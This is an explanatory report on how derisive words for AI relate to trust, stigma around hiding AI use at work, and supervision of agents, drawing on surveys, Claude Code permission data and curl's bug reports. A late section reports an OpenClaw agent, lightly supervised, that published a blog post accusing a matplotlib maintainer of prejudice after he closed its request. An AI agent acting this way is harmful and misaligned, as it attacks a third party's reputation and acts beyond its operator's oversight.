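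The team also scored each answer automatically. To measure human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For warmth and competence, they compared the answer's meaning with long lists of words that people associate with each quality or its opposite. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People increasingly described AI as a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often as a computer or search engine. The survey ended about a year before "clanker" became popular, so it can't show whether people saw AI as less warm after that.

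Demographics, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the differences in trust. The 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6%. The figures for willingness to use AI were slightly lower. Cheng and colleagues cite the 21% total as evidence that metaphors and perceptions "strongly predict" trust, but that total includes the 12% from demographics, date and frequency of use. Still, warmth and competence predicted trust about as well as frequency of use did. People who called AI a thief trusted it less and were more reluctant to use it, even after the team took the warmth, competence and human-likeness scores into account.

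One participant described AI as a computer that predicts the next word and has no understanding, which is close to calling it a "stochastic parrot". This answer scored low on competence but, oddly, positive on warmth. So did "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears", though neither sounds warm. Such errors may matter little when thousands of answers are averaged, but they make the method a poor way to score sarcasm and slang.

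Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) later tested warmth and competence directly in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They had 115 people exchange more than 2,000 messages with a chatbot and, for about half of them, varied how warm and how competent its answers were. People trusted the most competent version 2.3 points more than the least competent on a seven-point scale, while the difference between the warmest and coldest versions was 0.6 points. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human-like, but competence had no significant effect on that. The researchers varied the chatbot's behavior and did not test the effect of what people called it.

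### Intelligence, feelings and taking advice

Surveys of trust don't show whether people act on their opinions. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) compared 410 Americans' beliefs about ChatGPT with how often they took its advice. Each person answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They then saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT, which actually came from an earlier participant, and could change their own. In a separate task, they rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, such as reasoning, planning, fear and happiness.

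When the advice contradicted their answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched more often, and those who credited it with more feelings switched slightly less often. The researchers suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased. A phrase such as "stochastic parrot" denies that a model is intelligent, so people who believe it would probably take less of the model's advice. If "clanker" makes a machine seem more like a person, as Adam Aleksic thinks, it might also lead people to take less advice, because they would credit the machine with more feelings, but nobody has tested this.

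Taking more advice did not make people more accurate. They got 62.7% of the questions right before the advice and 63.1% afterwards, because the advice was no better than their own answers. In this task, a low opinion of ChatGPT therefore hardly reduced people's accuracy.

In the same study, people who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but were no more likely to take its advice. How much people said they trusted it on the countries task, however, matched their behaviour fairly well (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match). An employer may learn more by asking about trust in AI for a particular job than about trust in AI in general. But people answered the question about the task after doing it, and some may have based their answers on how often they had just followed ChatGPT's advice.

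### Knowing less and wanting it more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that, in most of its seven studies, people who knew more about AI were less inclined to use it. In the paper's online poll of 301 people, 64% predicted the opposite. If deflationary descriptions teach people how AI works, they may not make users more comfortable with it.

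In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text as written). Students who got ten more questions right averaged about half a point lower on the chatbot scale. In another study, 401 people took a different test, and those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

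The scale in the student study mixes delegation with checking. A student who chose 4 would have the chatbot write the assignment but correct its errors before submitting it, so a lower average could mean less delegation or more checking. But students who knew less were also more willing to use the chatbot at all, so at least part of the difference was in delegation.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. People who know little about AI are more likely to feel awe when it writes a poem or judges whether a joke is funny. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less were keener on AI products even though they thought AI less capable and feared it more. A phrase like "glorified autocomplete" might therefore reduce someone's enthusiasm by weakening the sense of magic, without lowering their estimate of what AI can do. But many people can repeat a phrase like "stochastic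 parrot" without understanding it, so using one isn't a reliable sign that someone knows much about AI.

The pattern also depends on the task. In the last study, with 1,006 people, those who knew more about AI were less willing to use it for tasks that seem to need human qualities such as humour or emotion, but more willing to use it for tasks that seem to need only abilities people and machines share, such as logic. Updating payment details in 600 customer files seems to be a logical task, so an office manager who learned more about AI might delegate it more readily, even if she became less interested in having a chatbot write her speeches.

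### When dislike causes both the word and the avoidance

As with "clanker", a survey can't separate the effect of the word "thief" from the attitude behind it. An illustrator who believes AI companies copied her drawings may call AI a thief and refuse to use it, but she would still refuse if she stopped saying the word.

Distrust can also lead people to use derisive words. Someone whose agent has deleted a week's work may start calling it a clanker because they no longer trust it. Good experiences with ChatGPT could lead a person both to think it intelligent and to take its advice, in which case talking down its intelligence might have little effect on whether they take the advice.

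Statistical adjustment only partly solves this problem. Cheng's team adjusted for how often people used AI, but not for a grievance like the illustrator's. The adjustment could also hide a real effect, because if calling AI a thief discourages people from using it, some of the word's effect will be attributed to low use. The survey also asked for the metaphor before it asked about trust, so putting an opinion into words may have influenced the trust ratings. Cheng and colleagues accept that their data can't show whether metaphors change behaviour.

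### The penalty for using AI at work

Stigma against people who use AI has better evidence of cause and effect. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, and *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes them in detail. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

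Their fears were realistic. In the second experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. The participants judged the AI users to be lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

In the third experiment, participants acting as hiring managers chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, knowing that their own pay would depend on how well the candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who frequently used it tended to prefer daily users. The fourth experiment found no penalty for AI users when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. People even thought AI users were a slightly better fit for it.

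Other experiments found a penalty for digital work, so that exception may not cover most of what office agents do. In *Research*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had engineers review identical code and told some of them that its author had used AI. These reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. In spring 2026, the software company Atlassian showed 961 American office workers the same email from an imaginary colleague, with or without a note saying that AI had helped. According to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project.

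The results may differ because the participants judged different things. Reif's participants predicted who would do a job well, and AI could plausibly help someone do the job. The engineers and office workers judged the author of a finished piece of work, and people who know that AI helped can give the author less of the credit. The type of task matters too. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) found in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* that people criticize using AI to write code far less than using it for social tasks.

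The penalty also seems to depend on the workplace. In Atlassian's experiment, it almost disappeared among people whose teams celebrated AI use. Those teams may differ in other ways, but hiring managers in Jessica Reif's experiment who used AI themselves also judged AI users more kindly. All these experiments asked people to judge strangers. Reif told Dolan that the effect could be weaker when people judge a colleague they know.

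### Relying less when somebody is counting

The AI users in these experiments could not react to being judged. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested whether workers give up useful help to look better. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the remote-work marketplace Upwork to identify 50 blurred images each. After choosing a category, such as "bear" or "truck", they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. They were right about 55% of the time on their own.

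The workers all knew that a human resources specialist would score their performance, and that the best would have a better chance of a second job at double the pay. For a third of them, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI.

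| What workers did | AI reliance private | AI reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers that were right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers whose reliance was visible took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at telling when to follow the AI. To check this, Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was private. Their improvement from using the AI fell to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by the workers whose reliance was visible. Being watched made people more reluctant to follow the AI, which reduced their improvement because the AI was much better at the task than they were.

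To find out what the workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose one compliment for their public profile. When the profile would also show whether they had used the AI more than average, the share who chose praise for confidence in their own judgement rose from 12% to 26%. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record did not make them more willing to use the AI.

The workers had reason to worry, judging by how they treated one another. Almog later asked returning workers to score other workers. The scorers' pay depended only on how accurate the people they scored would be. Even so, the scorers marked a person down slightly more for following the AI three extra times than for giving one wrong answer.

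The workers in the experiment expected disapproval without hearing an insult such as "botlicker". A team's slang might therefore add little to a fear that its members already have, or it could make that fear worse by confirming it.

### How many people hide it

Unlike Almog's workers, many office workers can conceal their reliance on AI, and survey estimates of how many do so differ. In a 2025 survey by WalkMe, a software company, 48.8% of American workers said they had hidden their use of AI to avoid judgement, as did 53.4% of top executives, according to Fortune (2025). A larger survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 57% of employees hide their use, according to Business Insider's *Researchers asked almost 50000 people how they use AI*. But nearly 80% of the 1,006 people in Atlassian's 2026 survey said they were open about their use with managers and colleagues.

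The wording probably explains part of the gap, since a person can be open about using AI in general and still hide it on one occasion. Concealment may also be declining. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of workers who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5% between WalkMe's 2025 and 2026 surveys. But people may also lie in surveys. Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where they had little to lose.

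People also keep quiet about using AI for reasons other than shame. In a survey covered by BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*, 45% of employees did not disclose their AI use. The youngest were mostly afraid of being judged or of seeming to cut corners, but older workers mostly saw no need to mention it. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that 66% of office professionals had used AI tools that they thought their employer didn't permit, which would give them a reason for secrecy even if their colleagues admired AI.

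Some workers hide that they don't use AI. In Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), 26% of workers said they had secretly avoided or refused AI. Their most common reason for limiting their use of it was pride (39%), followed by distrust in its accuracy (33%). This also matters for oversight, because a manager who thinks an AI agent wrote an employee's report may trust the agent with more than it can do.

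Companies with something to sell ran most of these surveys, and none included questions about slang. The surveys are good evidence that hidden AI use is common, but not that words like "botlicker" cause it.

### Delegation that colleagues can't check

These studies suggest how stigma could make supervision worse. An employee who fears being called lazy may rely less on AI while others are watching, as Almog's workers did, and lose some of its benefit. Or the employee may keep delegating to an agent in secret, so colleagues don't know to check its work. Researchers have measured only some of the steps in this argument.

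| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People think less of colleagues who use AI | Measured in several experiments, mostly with imaginary colleagues |
| Workers rely less on good AI advice when an evaluator can see it | Measured by Almog in a real job |
| People who expect disapproval are less willing to disclose AI use | Measured by Reif and colleagues as a stated intention |
| Many employees hide their AI use | Self-reported in surveys |
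| Insults such as "botlicker" make people hide it more | Inferred |
| Colleagues check hidden AI work less well, so more errors survive | Inferred |

The last step is plausible because colleagues seldom ask each other about AI use. In interviews for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), workers described removing signs of AI from their work to avoid stigma, and found it delicate to bring up someone else's use. An employee who rewrites an agent's report to sound more human also removes clues that might have led a reviewer to check its sources. Some people use personal devices to hide their AI use, which could leave the employer with no record of what an agent did.

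People may also hide their AI use most often in work where mistakes matter most. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites research in which people were more likely to conceal AI use when tasks were high-stakes, sensitive or closely tied to how others would judge them.

Hiding an agent's role in a report could leave more errors uncaught, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors and the employee who submits them catches 60. A colleague who knows that an agent wrote the reports looks up the sources and catches half of the remaining 40, leaving 20. A colleague who thinks the employee wrote them reads less suspiciously and catches a quarter, leaving 30. If the employee is too embarrassed to ask anybody to read them, all 40 remain.

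But the employee may also check more carefully for fear of being found out. If the employee then catches 80 errors instead of 60, and the unsuspecting colleague again catches a quarter of the rest, 15 survive, which is fewer than when the employee was open about using the agent. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who hide their AI use check the AI's work more or less than people who admit it, so it isn't certain that shame makes the finished work worse.

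The stigma may fade. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI becomes standard at work, knowing that a colleague uses it tells people less about that colleague. "Botlicker" would then be a weak insult because it would apply to nearly everyone in the office.

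## Reports from practice: programmers, agents and open-source maintainers

Employees who hide their use of AI from colleagues can't hide it from the company that runs the agent. In 2026 Anthropic published two sets of figures on how people use Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Most of the figures come from people's own work rather than tasks chosen by an experimenter.

### How much people check a coding agent

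In early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before every action unless the user had changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

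Anthropic concludes that people change their method as they learn. Beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who thought badly of the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. An interruption isn't always a sign of vigilance, either. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

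Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users supervise too little. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

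Parasuraman's participants also stopped catching failures after a period of steady automation. However, the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a change to Claude Code, which in most new sessions now uses an automated check instead of asking the user.

Somebody might stop reading the prompts because reading them can take more time than it saves. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds. If the user catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the prompts save time only if such a command would waste more than about ten hours. If the user catches 5%, the threshold rises to about 28 hours.

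Neither report breaks its figures down by what users call the agent, so neither can show whether people who say "clanker" check less. Slang probably can't make users much more careless about prompts, because they already approve 97% of them. It could still make them more careless about plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, perhaps because a plan comes up once and a prompt comes up dozens of times.

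### Programmers who say "clanker" and delegate anyway

David Heinemeier Hansson created Ruby on Rails, a widely used tool for building websites. In *Clankers with claws* (2026), he describes giving an agent its own computer and seeing how far it could get without help.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. OpenClaw connects a language model to a computer's operating system and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026 it had more stars, a sign of users' interest, than any other software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was also risky to use. Investigators eventually found 1,184 malicious add-ons in its marketplace.

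Hansson put the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from his personal data and logins. He told it to sign up for Fizzy, a tool for organising work. When it asked about an email address, he told it to open an account with HEY, his company's email service, and it did. It joined Fizzy, created a board with five business ideas, and illustrated them with pictures from the web. Later it accepted an invitation to his company's project software and greeted everyone in a chat room. Hansson says he made "zero corrections".

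He kept one strong safeguard by deciding beforehand what the agent could access. The essay describes almost no checking of individual steps, since he wanted to see how little help the agent needed. That seems sensible for a trial in which he could see the results at a glance and a bad business idea would do no harm. This approach would be less useful to the office manager with 600 customer files. The agent needs access to the files to edit them, and a virtual machine can't then stop it from entering the wrong account number.

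Hansson uses the word "clankers" only in the essay's title. In the text, he calls the agent Kef and says he is "thoroughly impressed". He is good evidence that a person can use the word and still delegate freely. Since he doesn't seem to feel contempt, though, his essay is poor evidence about its effects. Armin Ronacher, who also says "clanker" and uses agents every day, has a lower opinion than Hansson of what agents are, but not of how useful they are.

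The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was wary of OpenClaw without insulting it. Willison (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, quotes him as suspicious of running OpenClaw "specifically" but fond of the idea behind it. He was interested in NanoClaw, a smaller alternative whose core is about 4,000 lines of code, few enough to understand in full. Unlike a general insult, his distrust was aimed at one program and led to a practical step.

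All three are well-known programmers who know how to isolate a program or read its code, and all three chose to write about agents. A programmer who says "clanker" and refuses to use agents has no such experiment to describe, so essays like Hansson's can't show how common it is for people to use the insult and also use agents heavily.

### How curl's bug reports went from rubbish to useful

The best-documented workplace case of a derisive word for AI involves the people who receive AI output. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a program that transfers data over networks, almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. In *The pressure*, he estimates that curl has thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else, so a security flaw in it could affect almost anybody.

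From 2019 the project paid people who reported such flaws, and some reporters began using chatbots in the hope of a reward. In December 2023 one of them submitted a neat, well-written report claiming a serious flaw. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the problem. He asked where it was, received a series of invented answers and closed the report that afternoon. He complained that "better" rubbish was worse because it took longer to recognise.

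By July 2025, about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year were what Stenberg called "AI slop". In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) writes that three or four members of the seven-person security team examined each report, and each member usually spent half an hour on it but sometimes up to three hours. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. Stenberg published a list of the slop reports.

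A month later, on 11 August, a team at Google sent curl the first accurate report that seemed to involve AI. In September a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. The project made about 50 fixes from that list. Further lists from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle soon brought the total to more than 400 suspected issues. Slop reports kept coming meanwhile, and Stenberg (2025) wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* that the contrast proved "one AI is not necessarily like the other AI".

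The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. By April, Stenberg had declared the slop problem over. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports twice as many submissions as in 2025, almost all made with AI and most very good. The share of submissions that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell and then recovered.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
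| 2019 to January 2024 | 415 in total | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026, one batch from Anthropic's scanner | 45 | 11% |

The last row makes the scanner look worse than it was. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that 36 of the other 40 reports described ordinary bugs, worth knowing about but not dangerous, and only four described no bug at all. The project had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

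One of those four reports had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who applied the scanner's suggestions without reading them, because 41 of the 45 reports were sound, would have put a security hole into a program that almost everybody uses. The team found the mistake because people examined every report.

### Whether the word "slop" helped to filter reports

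Many opponents of AI advise Stenberg to "ignore the slop", meaning anything that involved AI. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) objects that "slop" implies content that is wrong, misleading or otherwise bad, whereas the reports he now gets are typically accurate, if much too long. He says that ignoring real vulnerabilities because an AI found them would leave curl's users exposed.

In the first half of 2025, discarding every report that looked AI-made would have removed about a fifth of the reports and, as far as Stenberg knew, no accurate report from an AI. But the same rule would have discarded Google's report on 11 August, which described a real vulnerability. By October 2026 it would have discarded everything, because all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months involved AI to some extent. The losses would have included the 35 published vulnerabilities that Aisle's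 engineers found with AI tools, a total given in Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026).

In January 2024, Stenberg predicted that maintainers would learn to dismiss reports that showed signs of AI, and said this would be unfortunate for people who had used AI only to translate or polish their English.

The curl team doesn't appear to have used the word "slop" to dismiss reports without checking them. Stenberg generally called a report slop after somebody had examined it. He and a colleague worked through Rogers's first list within a couple of days, although it came from an AI tool at the height of the slop problem. Rogers, in *Retrospective*, calls testing the scanners on curl a "calculated decision" and points out that the project had famously denounced AI slop. The team still accepted the true reports.

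Outside rules also discourage maintainers from carelessly dismissing vulnerability reports. Each publicly known vulnerability gets an identification number, called a CVE. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that if the curl project refuses a number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue one. An office worker who dismisses an agent's sound report as slop usually faces no such appeal.

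The label may have done more to deter bad reporters than to sort their reports. In a talk covered by the news site LWN, Stenberg described what he had tried. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough to stop the large number of bad reports.

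It is hard to say what did stop it, because within a few months curl ended its rewards and moved its reporting system to another site and back, while the AI tools improved a great deal. Ridicule may also have deterred some people with true findings from submitting AI-written reports, because they didn't want to risk being on Stenberg's list, but nobody can count how many.

People also use "slop" for reports they know to be true. In autumn 2025, Google's AI tool found a bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. The bug affected only the opening frames of a 1995 video game. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reports that the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg questioned whether a trillion-dollar company should send them such bugs without fixes. They were objecting to the unpaid work. According to TechSpot, they fixed the bug quickly despite calling the report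 slop.

### When the sender hasn't checked the agent's work

Better reports have not made the maintainers' work easier. In one week of October 2026, curl received about ten new vulnerability reports a day. Few were rubbish that the team could throw away, and Stenberg described the project's key maintainers as overloaded. Since 26 October, people have had to report minor flaws in public, partly so that more volunteers can help assess them.

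The project has also received many more proposed code changes made with AI. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* doesn't mind this if the changes are good, but suspects that some contributors send long AI-written explanations because they don't understand what their agent produced. If so, they delegated the work without checking it. They have little reason to check, since a mistake does them little harm and the maintainers have to find it. The employee in Huang's model is in the same position and checks less than the employer would like.

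The project now allows each contributor only two open proposed changes at a time, whether or not they use AI, so the limit doesn't depend on spotting AI or insulting it. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain a problem briefly in their "own human voice" and not to paste in massive AI-generated explanations. Explaining a flaw in a few sentences requires understanding it, so this request may improve supervision more than insulting the agent does.

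### The agent that wrote about a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 a user who had no contempt for an AI agent got into trouble by supervising it very lightly. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how an account run by an OpenClaw agent submitted a request to make a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. According to PC Gamer, the task was open only to human contributors. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it in a reply to the closed request.

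The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* describes the setup. Like Hansson, the operator used a virtual machine and gave the agent its own accounts. The agent ran on a schedule, looking for projects, writing code and submitting it without asking. The operator gave it "very little guidance" and sent short messages such as "Respond how you want." The operator claims not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

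The only source for much of this is an anonymous person with a reason to deny having planned the attack, although Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the post by itself. The operator also released the instructions that gave the agent its personality. These described the agent as important and as a "scientific programming God", and directed it not to back down and not to be "a slop programmer".

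Hansson and this operator used the same program, isolated it in the same way and let it act with few checks, though Hansson wrote about "clankers" and the operator about a god. The operator's agent did more harm because it worked unattended for long periods among strangers, whereas Hansson gave his agent small jobs and looked at the results. The virtual machine could protect the operator's files but not Shambaugh's reputation. The flattering file may also have contributed to the harm, because the agent read it as instructions, but that would be an effect of the words on the agent rather than on how closely the operator watched it.

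### Whether the word or the experience came first

A project can be contemptuous of AI slop and still rely on AI tools. In January 2026, curl was still promising to "publicly ridicule" anyone who submitted AI slop. That May, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) credited AI tools with prompting two to three hundred bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. The team also uses AI to review proposed code changes. It directed its contempt at bad reports and the people who sent them, so it could still use good tools.

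Stenberg began to complain about slop only after curl received rubbish reports, and stopped calling the reports slop once they improved. Suspicion can follow experience too. On the blog Adventures in Nodeland, a maintainer of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, describes using an agent to help assess incoming AI-written vulnerability reports. The maintainer runs the agent on a virtual machine and repeatedly challenges its conclusions, having made mistakes in the past by being "too trusting".

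A bad experience could therefore explain both the insult and any closer checking, as with the user whose agent deleted a week's work. None of these accounts describes what colleagues checked if they had heard the word but hadn't had the bad experience themselves.
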